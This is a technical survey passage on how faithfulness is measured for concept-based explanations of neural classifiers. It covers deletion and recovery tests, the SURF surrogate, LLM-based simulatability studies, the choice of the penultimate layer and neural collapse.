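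$$\mu F = \underset{|S| = m}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\varphi_i,\ \ g(uV^\top) - g(u_{-S}V^\top)\Big),$$

where $S$ is a random set of $m$ concepts and $u_{-S}$ is $u$ with those coefficients set to zero. The correlation is high if sets with a large total importance also cause a large fall in the logit.

These tests evaluate the importance scores for a given set of concepts but reveal little about whether the concepts are the right ones. When the curve starts from the rebuilt activation, whatever the concepts failed to capture is already missing. If a classifier relies mainly on something the dictionary left out, the concepts it contains can still be ranked correctly and produce a good curve.

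A more general problem with removal is that the output may change because the network has received something unlike anything in its training, rather than because the removed part was important. Researchers first ran into this with heatmaps. As *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts, a test called ROAR is meant to separate the two effects by retraining the model on inputs with the content removed. A later test, ROAD, fills in the gaps instead, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Retraining also means that the test measures a different classifier from the one being explained.

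At early layers, some concepts are active on every input. Deleting one of them might disrupt the whole network, whatever the concept represents, because later layers rely on it always being present. *FaCT* (2025), which proposes a new importance score for image networks, therefore includes a deletion test at early layers in which these "always-on" concepts can't be deleted. The new score still produced a steeper fall than gradients or Sobol indices. Excluding always-on concepts is a sensible precaution when comparing layers, because otherwise an early layer could score well simply because it is easy to disrupt.

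### How much performance the concepts recover

A recovery score tests the dictionary as a whole. The analyst replaces the original activations with the rebuilt ones and measures how much of the classifier's performance survives. Because even a useless replacement gets some answers right, the score compares the result with a baseline in which the activations carry no information about the input:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with rebuilt activations} - \text{accuracy with ablated activations}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy with ablated activations}}$$

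Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate. Replacing every activation with the average activation (mean ablation) reduces its accuracy to 25%, and replacing them with rebuilt activations gives 85%. The score is then

$$R = \frac{85 - 25}{92 - 25} = \frac{60}{67} \approx 0.90.$$

So the concepts recover about 90% of the accuracy that the ablation removed. ConceptSHAP, which learns concepts by maximising a score of this form, uses the accuracy of random guessing as its baseline. If that were 10%, the score would be 75/82, or about 0.91. The baseline makes little difference here, but it can make recovery scores misleading at sites such as MLP outputs, where ablation may leave most of the accuracy intact.

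A score of 0.90 is compatible with quite different degrees of faithfulness, because accuracy compares predictions with the true labels, not with the classifier's original predictions. In this example, the rebuilt activations could have changed as few as 7% of the predictions, or as many as 23% if they corrected all the classifier's mistakes and introduced new ones. An explanation of the classifier should reproduce its mistakes too, so agreement with the original predictions, or the divergence between the original and new class probabilities, is a better measure.

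A high recovery score also doesn't make an explanation useful. Treating every neuron as a concept would give a perfect score of 1, since it leaves the activations unchanged, but would teach us nothing. The score doesn't depend on the importance values either, so they could be completely wrong without affecting it.

### SURF: predicting the logits from the explanation alone

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that problems like these have made unsupervised concept methods look more faithful than they are. One problem is that each new method came with its own test, so the published scores can't be compared with each other. ACE covers parts of the image in grey, MCD paints over them with plausible content, and HU-MCD masks them throughout the network. CRAFT sets concept coefficients to zero. CDISCO, which extracts concepts with SVD,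 also has a test that sets some of the network's weights to zero.

Kumar and Ahuja make two objections to deletion tests in general. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, because setting it to zero may not remove it completely and may also affect other concepts. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that the network produces for real inputs, in which case its response to them reveals little about its normal behaviour. In earlier work on heatmaps, researchers hid a model's reliance on features it wasn't supposed to use by modifying it to behave differently on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and leave them out of their comparison.

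The objection about unrealistic activations seems too strong for the penultimate layer, because the logits are computed linearly from that layer. It is much more serious at early layers, where the rest of the network is highly non-linear and can respond to such activations unpredictably. Those are also the layers for which someone choosing a depth would most need a reliable test.

The alternative to deletion is a surrogate, a function that predicts the classifier's outputs from the explanation. If it succeeds, the explanation contains what someone would need to work out the prediction. ICE and ConceptSHAP use tests of this kind, but their surrogates do more than any person could do by looking at a list of concepts. Both rebuild the full activation and pass it through the classifier's own head, and ConceptSHAP also trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding, with about a million parameters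 in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, and both tests check only one class, either the predicted or the true one.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's coefficient by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{c,k}\,u_{c,k}$$

Here $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted logit for class $c$, $u_{c,k}$ is the coefficient of the class's $k$-th concept, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is that concept's importance for the class. The surrogate has no trainable parameters. It has the same form as the classifier's final layer, which computes each logit by projecting the activation onto one direction per class and multiplying by the length of that class's weight vector.

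SURF then compares the surrogate with the classifier across all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference between their logits. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over inputs:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\,|p_c(x) - \hat{p}_c(x)|$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the fraction of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes.

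To evaluate the tests, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs in 101 classes. The perfect explanation used the head's own weight vectors as concepts and their lengths as importances. The second used the same concepts with random importances, and the third used random concepts and random importances. The table shows the probability error under each surrogate, which should start at zero and rise from left to right.

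| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passes the check. The ConceptSHAP surrogate did badly with the perfect explanation but matched the classifier's top class 97.6% of the time with random concepts, so a high score from it means very little. The ICE surrogate's failure is less serious because it does detect bad concepts, although it can't detect bad importance scores, which it never uses. The check also suits SURF, since the perfect explanation is the final layer and SURF has the same form.

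Agreement on the top class is a weak test of an explanation. With random importances, the SURF surrogate still predicted the classifier's top class 97.5% of the time, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

The main benchmark gave each method five concepts per class. For the SAE, this meant 505 concepts shared between the 101 classes, with five active at a time. These are the results for the same ResNet-50:

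| Method | Probability error (lower is better) | Logit error (lower is better) | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's explanation identifies the classifier's answer for nine images in ten but gets nearly all the probabilities wrong, so how faithful it appears depends heavily on the measure. The SAE also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, but its error was 0.226 on an InceptionV3 and 0.567 on a VGG11, so a good result on one network doesn't carry over to another. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE surrogate's estimates differed from the model's by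 an average of 3.67 years. ICE and CRAFT couldn't run on this model because its activations included negative values.

Using more concepts didn't reliably reduce the two errors. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of them, and the SAE's results went up and down. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. With many concepts, MCD overtook HU-MCD, although HU-MCD had done better in a deletion test in its own paper.

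Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons for the failures. One is that most methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class. To predict all the logits for a photograph, the surrogate has to use the concepts of every class, including 100 sets learned only from images of other classes. MCD and HU-MCD also learn concepts this way but do better, which Kumar and Ahuja attribute to the methods' use of subspaces. The other reason is that most methods aren't designed to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can fully account for the logits only by adding an uninterpretable remainder, which can't be part of an explanation shown to a user.

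These reasons are plausible but don't explain ConceptSHAP, which shares its concepts between classes and is explicitly designed to preserve accuracy. Mismatched units may be part of the problem. SURF treats importance as the number of logit points per unit of a concept, whereas CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance and ICE's TCAV scores are fractions of inputs. In the police van example, the SURF surrogate could never predict the fourth crop's logit of −2, because Sobol indices and NMF coefficients are never negative. This is true even though the concepts reconstruct the activation perfectly. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances directly from the head's weights, which gives them the right units. CRAFT's concepts may therefore be better than its score suggests, but its users see Sobol indices and can't work out the logits from those either.

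SURF works only at the final linear layer, so it can compare extraction methods at the penultimate layer but can't show whether an earlier layer would be a better choice. Earlier in the network, the logits are not a weighted sum of the concepts, so a linear surrogate would fail even if the concepts were exactly the ones the classifier uses. Kumar and Ahuja leave an extension to intermediate layers for future work. Until one exists, anyone comparing layers has to rely on deletion, insertion and recovery, despite their flaws.

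### Can someone use the explanation to predict the classifier?

Simulatability is the accuracy with which someone who has seen an explanation can predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs. It depends on the whole explanation, including the labels, which the other tests do not cover, and it can be measured for any extraction site. The husky and wolf study for CRAFT measured it with people, but human studies are too expensive for comparing many methods, so *ConSim* uses language models instead.

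Each experiment has three phases. The simulator, the language model playing the user, first reads a task description, sometimes with the most important concepts for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without seeing any explanations. The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would match the classifier only about half the time.

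Poché and colleagues ran about 24,000 such experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. The tasks were identifying occupations from biographies, judging two sets of film reviews, and recognising emotions in tweets. The classifiers were DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B, split at the penultimate layer. The researchers compared five extraction methods with two baselines, one that treats each neuron as a concept and one that gives no explanation. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable, so they ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under identical conditions.

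NMF came first overall. SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second, followed by single neurons, no explanation, PCA and SVD. On this measure, PCA and SVD explanations were worse than no explanation. NMF also came first with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

NMF came first, but the ranking might be different on the activations of an ordinary text classifier. NMF requires non-negative activations, so the researchers could run it only on versions of DistilBERT and T5 that they had modified with a ReLU and fine-tuned. Single neurons beat NMF on the modified DistilBERT and came second or third in the comparison of the three simulators.

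A more serious problem is that the simulators may not have needed the explanations. When the prompts used the real class names, explanations made no clear difference, and Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself. They therefore also ran experiments with anonymous classes, in which "surgeon" became "Class_0", and found that explanations clearly helped.

Poché and colleagues followed up both findings in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used four newer simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B), six datasets and 50 random selections of texts for each setting. They also tested heatmaps over words and written justifications, and replaced NMF with semi-NMF. The ranking was broadly the same, with SAEs first and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

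With real class names, however, concept explanations generally added only one to three percentage points for Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, which averaged around 64–68%. For Llama, explanations lowered the scores. Simulators gave the same answer under both prompts 77–90% of the time, depending on the pair compared, even when one prompt contained only the task description and the class names. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with that minimal prompt. To score that high, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The simulators did so without having seen any of the classifier's predictions, perhaps because some texts mislead both models.

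The simulators most clearly judged the text themselves, instead of predicting the classifier's output, on IMDB, a set of film reviews. With the minimal prompt, every simulator matched the true label more than 90% of the time, but across all prompts their agreement with the classifier was 45–53%. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output didn't fix this and generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the classes included emotions that are hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance.

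Anonymous classes have a different weakness, which is that an explanation can score well just by giving the simulator the class names. The researchers showed this with a deliberately uninformative explanation that uses the class names themselves as concepts, so the explanation for "Class_0" is just "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works. With anonymous classes, it still scored higher than every real method, 2.2 points above the SAE and 13.8 points above no explanation. With real names, it scored only 0.2 points above no explanation.

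This casts doubt on what the *ConSim* ranking measures. Much of the difference between methods appeared when the classes were anonymous, and one of the NMF concepts for the biographies was labelled "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth". A simulator given this label for an anonymous class can infer the occupation. NMF may therefore have done well partly because its concepts resemble the classes, not because they show how the classifier reaches its decisions.

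Even a good explanation has little effect on a simulator that can already guess the answer, so the follow-up results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on harder or unfamiliar tasks, including more texts that the classifier gets wrong, using several simulators, and using the class-name explanation as a standard baseline. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of the explanations.

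## The case for the penultimate layer in image classifiers

Most unsupervised concept methods for image classifiers use activations from the penultimate layer or one close to it. The main support for this practice comes from Fel and colleagues' 2023 comparison of PCA, NMF and K-means, which also included an experiment on depth and two theorems about importance scores. The theorems are correct but don't fully justify the advice to "use the penultimate layer", and the experiment covers only one network.

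### How the practice began

Fel and colleagues say that ACE, ICE and CRAFT generally relied on a deep layer without giving quantitative or theoretical reasons. This is a little unfair to ACE and ICE. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 to see where distances between activations best matched the visual similarity of image segments. Earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours, and later ones objects. They chose a late block called "mixed_8" as the best compromise. Two more blocks come after it, so ACE, which started this line of work, didn't use the penultimate layer.

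Zhang and colleagues gave the core of the theoretical argument for the penultimate layer in their 2020 work on ICE. Late layers contain higher-level concepts, and they leave less of the network to approximate when estimating importance. If only average pooling and a linear map remain, each unit of a concept has the same effect on the logit in every image. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this layer was the best one to use, though they also described its suitability as an assumption.

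In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues saw the need to pick a layer in advance as a flaw in earlier methods. Their method still starts at the top of the network and moves to earlier layers only for concepts that people can't understand.

### The ResNet50 experiment

To test the practice, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from four blocks of a ResNet50, B2 to B5. Only average pooling and the head come after B5. At each block they applied PCA, NMF and K-means, and computed the five measures they had used to compare the methods: reconstruction error, sparsity, stability, and two measures of how realistic the rebuilt activations are. They averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. (ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these were presumably crops.) They plot the results as curves and describe a trend that favours the last block.

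They then tested eight importance scores on NMF concepts from each block. Averaged across the scores, results on deletion, insertion and the correlation test $\mu F$ all improved towards the end of the network.

This is a narrow basis for general advice. The ten classes come from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with classes chosen to be easy to tell apart, such as parachutes and petrol pumps. Concepts that separate two similar species might behave differently with depth. Wider tests are feasible, since Akash and colleagues compared extraction methods on 500 classes. The last layer was also the best of only four layers, and its reconstructions still left out much of the activations.

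### Why importance is easy to compute there

The theoretical argument depends on the head being linear. Let $w$ be the head's weight vector for the class we want to explain, and $b$ its constant term. The rebuilt activation is a sum of concept vectors, $\sum_i u_i v_i$, so its logit is

$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

Each concept therefore contributes

$$c_i = u_i\,(v_i \cdot w),$$

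which is the amount of the concept in the input multiplied by how strongly its vector aligns with the class weights. This contribution doesn't depend on which other concepts are present. Four importance scores recover it, or at least put the concepts in the same order:

- **Gradient times input.** The derivative of $y$ with respect to $u_i$ is $v_i \cdot w$ everywhere. Multiplying it by $u_i$ gives $c_i$.
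- **Integrated gradients.** This averages a slope that never changes, so with a baseline of zero it also gives $c_i$. (The appendix by Fel and colleagues has $c_i/2$, apparently because of a slip in the integral. Halving every score doesn't change the order.)
- **Occlusion.** Setting $u_i$ to zero removes one term from the sum, so the logit falls by $c_i$.
- **RISE.** This method, which also comes from research on heatmaps, multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1. The score for a concept is the average logit when that concept stays at full strength. The others then keep half their contribution on average, which gives $b + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sum_j c_j + c_i\big)$. Only the last term differs between concepts.

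Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that these four scores are optimal for the deletion and insertion tests. To see why, suppose we insert $n$ concepts and want the highest possible logit. If our set leaves out a concept with a larger contribution than one it includes, swapping the two raises the logit. The best set therefore consists of the $n$ concepts with the largest contributions. The best set of three also contains the best set of two, so a single ranking is optimal at every step. The same reasoning applies to deletion, where the aim is the lowest possible logit. Fel and colleagues prove this with matroids, mathematical structures in which choosing the best available item at each step always gives the best total. Their proof covers any score that orders the concepts by contribution.

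The argument fails once concepts interact, as they can at earlier layers. Suppose concept A adds 1 to the logit, while B and C add 3 together but nothing separately. The best single concept is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is optimal for selecting both one concept and two.

Theorem 3.2 extends the result to $\mu F$. At the penultimate layer, removing a set $S$ lowers the logit by exactly $\sum_{i \in S} c_i$. If the importance scores are the contributions, this is also the total importance of the set, so the correlation is 1. RISE also reaches 1, because every set in the test has the same size, so the constant part of the score adds the same amount to each set's total. This theorem is stricter than the first because the scores must be a positive multiple of the contributions, plus or minus a constant, and not just be in the right order.

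### An example with three concepts

Suppose the concept vectors are $v_1 = (1,0,1)$, $v_2 = (0,2,0)$ and $v_3 = (1,1,0)$, the class weights are $w = (0.5, -0.2, 1.0)$, the coefficients are $u = (1, 1, 6)$, and the logit has no constant term. The alignments $v_i \cdot w$ are 1.5, −0.4 and 0.3. Multiplying them by the coefficients gives contributions of 1.5, −0.4 and 1.8, which add up to a logit of 2.9. The rebuilt activation, $(7, 8, 1)$, gives the same logit, since $7 \times 0.5 - 8 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 1.0 = 2.9$.

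| Score | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | Concept 1 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.8 | Concept 3 |
| RISE | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.35 | Concept 3 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.57 | Concept 3 |

The plain gradient ranks concept 1 first because one unit of it has the largest effect, but this input contains six units of concept 3. If we delete the concepts in the gradient's order, the logit goes from 2.9 to 1.4, then −0.4, then 0. In the correct order it falls faster, going from 2.9 to 1.1, then −0.4, then 0. On sets of one concept, the gradient's $\mu F$ is about 0.70, compared with 1 for the four optimal scores.

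The choice of score still matters at the penultimate layer. The network is linear from this layer on, so the gradient is constant. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the coefficients, therefore gives the same values as the plain gradient. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, gives zero for every concept.

CRAFT's Sobol index isn't one of the four optimal scores either. With a linear head it equals $c_i^2 / \sum_j c_j^2$, which discards the sign. It ranks the concepts correctly here only because the negative contribution is small. If concept 2 had a coefficient of 5, it would contribute −2.0 and rank first, yet deleting it would raise the logit from 1.3 to 3.3.

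### The concepts can still be wrong

The derivation never uses how the method found the concept vectors. The theorems would hold equally well for vectors drawn at random.

They also concern the rebuilt activation, which is not quite the one the network computed. If $r$ is the part of the activation that the concepts fail to reconstruct, the classifier's actual logit is

$$b + \sum_i c_i + r \cdot w.$$

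Zhang and colleagues included this last term in their formula for ICE, but it doesn't appear in the theorems.

What the concepts miss can matter even when the reconstruction error is low, as with K-means on the police vans. Suppose activations in the example have a fourth number, which is 1 for this input and has a class weight of 1.0, and all three concept vectors have a zero there. The concepts then miss less than 1% of the activation's squared length, but they account for only 2.9 of the actual logit of 3.9. Gradient times input would still get a perfect $\mu F$.

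Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, deal with this by treating whatever lies outside the concepts as one more concept. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant term. They also measure how much of the class weight vector the concepts cover:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to every concept. In the example with a fourth number, $\eta$ is about 0.56. To explain why a ResNet50 recognised a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues used enough concepts for $\eta$ to reach 0.5. They interpreted some of these as livery, blue lights and tyres. The remainder mostly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the logit. Reporting the remainder is more honest than dropping it, but it still contains half of the weight vector's squared length.

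Different methods can also find different concepts at the same layer, as CRAFT and FACE did for "gray hair". With a linear head, we can calculate each concept's exact contribution within either set, but we can't determine which set to use.

Evidence that concepts at this layer are faithful to the classifier is mixed. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt activations from 30 or more NMF or PCA concepts per class and found that accuracy fell by only 2–5%, although they considered only five candidate classes per image. Bhusal and colleagues found that, for English springers, reconstructions from CRAFT and ICE kept the correct label but shifted the class probabilities considerably. Kumar and Ahuja judged every method they tested unfaithful, even at this layer.

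### What one linear layer can explain

A ResNet50 has 50 layers with weights, not counting those on its shortcut connections. Concepts at the penultimate layer explain what the last layer does with the output of the other 49.

Concepts extracted at the penultimate layer are often useful for showing clearly which evidence led to a decision. Fel and colleagues looked at images that a ResNet50 had wrongly classified as lemons. For an image of an orange, the leading concept was the texture of the peel, which oranges and lemons share. For an image of a cathedral roof, it was the shape of a lemon wedge.

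But the penultimate layer can't explain why the network detected a lemon wedge in a roof. The network might have responded to the outline, to ribs radiating from a point, or to something else. This detection happened in earlier layers, and the mistake probably did too, since the head was right to count a lemon wedge as evidence for a lemon. The theorems guarantee an accurate account of the final step, which is the easiest to understand in this case.

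Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that their approach could work at earlier layers if the rest of the network is approximated by a linear function around each input. The contributions would then add up only approximately, with an error that depends on how curved the network is near that input.

### Other architectures

The logit equation holds for any network that ends in a linear layer, including most transformers. Some of the other advantages that ICE and CRAFT have on a ResNet50 don't carry over as easily.

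One advantage of the penultimate layer is that an analyst can show where in the image each part of a logit came from. In a ResNet50, average pooling and the final layer are both linear, so a concept's contribution to the logit is the average of its contributions at the 49 positions in the grid. According to Vielhaben and colleagues, this also works for Inception-style networks and for vision transformers that average over their patches, such as Swin. It doesn't work for transformers whose head receives only a classification token. It also doesn't work for VGG, an older convolutional design, because three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them follow the last grid, so no layer has both a linear head and a map of locations.

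Fel and colleagues recommend extracting concepts with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) at the penultimate layer and estimating their importance with integrated gradients. If a transformer's activations include negative values, NMF can't be used on them, though their theorems still apply.

### Whether the tests favour late layers

Each test in the experiment on depth measured how well an explanation accounts for the computation after the cut. A later cut leaves less computation to account for, so better scores may simply reflect an easier task.

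Comparisons of heatmap methods have the same problem. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out that some heatmap methods explain the whole network, while others start from the last grid of activations and explain only the classification head. Comparing them directly favours the second group. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same layers, the differences between some of them essentially vanished. They didn't study concepts, but their reasoning also applies to concept methods, which split the network in the same way.

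In the extreme case, we could cut the network at the logits and treat each class as a concept. The reconstruction would be perfect, and deleting the "van" concept would remove the entire van logit. The explanation would pass every test of importance, but we would learn only that the network answered "van" because its score for vans was high.

The theorems show that part of the experiment's outcome was fixed in advance. The network is linear after B5, so for the scores that the theorems cover, $\mu F$ is 1 at that block whatever the concepts are, and it can't be higher at any earlier block. We would expect an improvement towards the output even if the concepts at B5 were no better than those at B3. Repeating the experiment with random concept vectors at each block would show how much of the trend depends on the learned concepts.

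In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues also note that gradients become noisier the further a layer is from the output. A gradient-based importance score may therefore give poor results at an early layer even if the network relies heavily on the concepts found there.

The measures of extraction quality also have problems. Activations from the same class tend to become more alike towards the output, so a few vectors can reconstruct them well even if those vectors mean nothing to a person. The two measures of realism are distances between activations, and distances at different layers may not be comparable. In the comparison of extraction methods, the implausibility scores depended far more on the network than on the method, and they could likewise differ between blocks of the same network.

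Some biases favour early layers. Always-on concepts can make early layers look good in the deletion test, and so can using the same number of concepts at every layer when measuring reconstruction. ResNet50's blocks widen with depth, from 256 numbers per position at B2 to 2,048 at B5. Twenty-five concepts therefore span about a tenth of the available dimensions at B2 but only about 1% at B5, which should make reconstruction harder at B5. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), which extracts concepts separately at each layer of vision models, controls for this by using eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels. On a ResNet50, that would mean 2,048 concepts at B2 and 16,384 at B5. This makes the comparison between layers fairer but produces far too many concepts for a person to read through.

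The experiment is decent evidence that importance scores are more reliable near the output, as the theory predicts, but weak evidence that the concepts found there are better.

### Later work that keeps the default

Later papers have mostly adopted the penultimate layer without testing it again. Bhusal and colleagues say in a footnote that FACE could use any layer. They chose the penultimate one to match earlier work and to capture class-level concepts, because earlier layers tend to respond to edges and textures. Kumar and Ahuja also followed earlier work when they designed SURF for the final linear layer. Using a common layer is reasonable in papers that compare extraction methods, because it makes their results comparable. But these papers add no evidence about depth, so the penultimate layer's popularity is little reason to think it is the right choice.

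Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, also used the penultimate layer, but they checked that choice. They wanted to know which features recur across 162 vision models, and chose this layer because it is closest to the model's output. For each model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of 22,248 object images, then applied a form of NMF to the similarities. These similarities are never negative, so the method also works for transformers. However, the resulting 50 dimensions per model are groupings of images, not directions in activation space, so an analyst can't delete one and run the rest through the head.

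People then looked at the images that scored highest on a sample of these dimensions. They found no shared meaning or appearance in 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred in other models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. So even at the penultimate layer, much of what a decomposition finds may have no clear description. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. At each depth, the dimensions that more models shared were again easier to interpret. The proportion of dimensions that captured the meaning of objects increased with depth, which supports the claim that late layers contain more object-level concepts. However, the study didn't measure whether the models use these concepts to classify images.

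## What earlier layers show that the penultimate layer hides

When the ResNet50 found a lemon wedge in a cathedral roof, the penultimate layer revealed a clear concept but not how the network had arrived at it. A more basic problem is that this layer may contain few distinct concepts. Training rewards a classifier for giving every police van the same label, whichever part of the van the photograph shows. Once a wheel and some lettering have both counted as evidence for "police van", classification no longer requires the difference between them, and the network may have removed it by the penultimate layer.

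### How a class can shrink to a point

*CRAFT* connects this merging of concepts to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this phase, the penultimate activations of each class moved closer to their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart. The head's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean, so the head in effect chose the class whose mean was nearest.

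The ratio of variation within classes to variation between them shows how far a layer has collapsed:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^\ell)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^\ell)}$$

The ratio is the average squared distance between an activation at layer $\ell$ and its class mean, divided by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) plots it for trained networks of several depths. The ratio falls by roughly the same factor at each layer up to the penultimate one, so the concepts seem to merge gradually rather than disappear at a single layer.

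The invented numbers below show how this would affect a dictionary. Two crops of police vans, one showing a wheel and the other lettering, pass through a network that represents each crop with two numbers at each layer. The last column gives the share of the activations' squared length that a single concept can reconstruct.

| Layer | Wheel crop | Lettering crop | Reconstructed by one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
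| Early | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 50% |
| Middle | (6, 4) | (4, 6) | 96% |
| Penultimate | (5.1, 4.9) | (4.9, 5.1) | 99.96% |

At the early layer, the analyst needs two concepts, which are easy to name. At the penultimate layer, the single concept $(1,1)$ is almost enough, and both crops contain the same amount of it. The only sensible label is "police van". NMF with two concepts could still return $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but the wheel crop would then have coefficients of 5.1 and 4.9. A little noise could change which crops rank highest for each concept, and the analyst relies on those crops to label the concepts.

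The concept $(1,1)$ would also score very well on faithfulness tests. If the head's weights for the class are $(1,1)$, in line with the class mean, both crops have a logit of 10, and deleting the concept reduces both logits to 0. The explanation is correct because the head doesn't distinguish wheels from lettering, but it is no more informative than treating the class itself as a concept.

### How far real classifiers collapse

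According to *Hypernym Bias* (2025), full collapse appears only when a network classifies its whole training set correctly. ImageNet classifiers that train on randomly altered images may never reach that accuracy. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that in practice the deepest activations vary less within a class than those of intermediate layers, but don't collapse fully. Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to images outside the training set.

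The earlier comparison of extraction methods gives another reason for doubt. NMF left a relative error of 0.57 at the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, even though each dictionary covered a single class. If each class had shrunk to a point, one concept would have reconstructed it almost perfectly. (Crops probably vary more than whole photographs, so whole photographs might look more collapsed.)

A network that has collapsed by the usual measures can still retain finer distinctions than its training labels make. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until its penultimate activations formed five tight groups. They then searched for two clusters within each group and trained a linear classifier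 to predict the cluster from the activation. This classifier recovered the original ten classes on test images with more than 93% accuracy, although the network was never trained on those labels. Subgroups remained visible even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

So a distinction can be hard to see in the penultimate layer and still be present there. However, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE before clustering, which preserves which points are neighbours even when the distances are tiny. NMF minimises squared error, and reconstructing tiny differences reduces that error very little. Airplanes and dogs also differ much more than two photographs of police vans do, so distinctions within an ordinary class may survive less well. And since the network assigned airplanes and dogs to the same class, a concept that separated them would have little importance for its output.

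### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

CRAFT's remedy is to split unclear concepts again at an earlier layer, in five steps.

1. Factorise the late-layer activations of crops from one class with NMF. This gives each crop a coefficient for each concept.
2. Pick a concept whose strongest crops don't seem to have anything in common.
3. Find the 90th percentile of that concept's coefficients and keep only the crops above it. These are the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest.
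4. Run those crops through the network again, record their activations at an earlier layer, and apply NMF to them. The new concept vectors are the sub-concepts.
5. If a sub-concept is still unclear, repeat the process at a layer further back.

Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary per-class extraction is already a step of this kind. The images of a class form one group at the logits, and the analyst splits that group using activations from the layer before. The method needs plenty of data because each step discards nine-tenths of it, so 10,000 crops become 1,000 after one split and 100 after two.

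Two human studies tested whether sub-concepts are easier to understand than the concepts they come from. The participants were 36 machine learning experts and 37 people without special knowledge of computer vision. In the first study, they saw five crops from one class and picked the one that belonged to a different concept. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the second, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups suited it better.

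| Result | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd one out, concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd one out, sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
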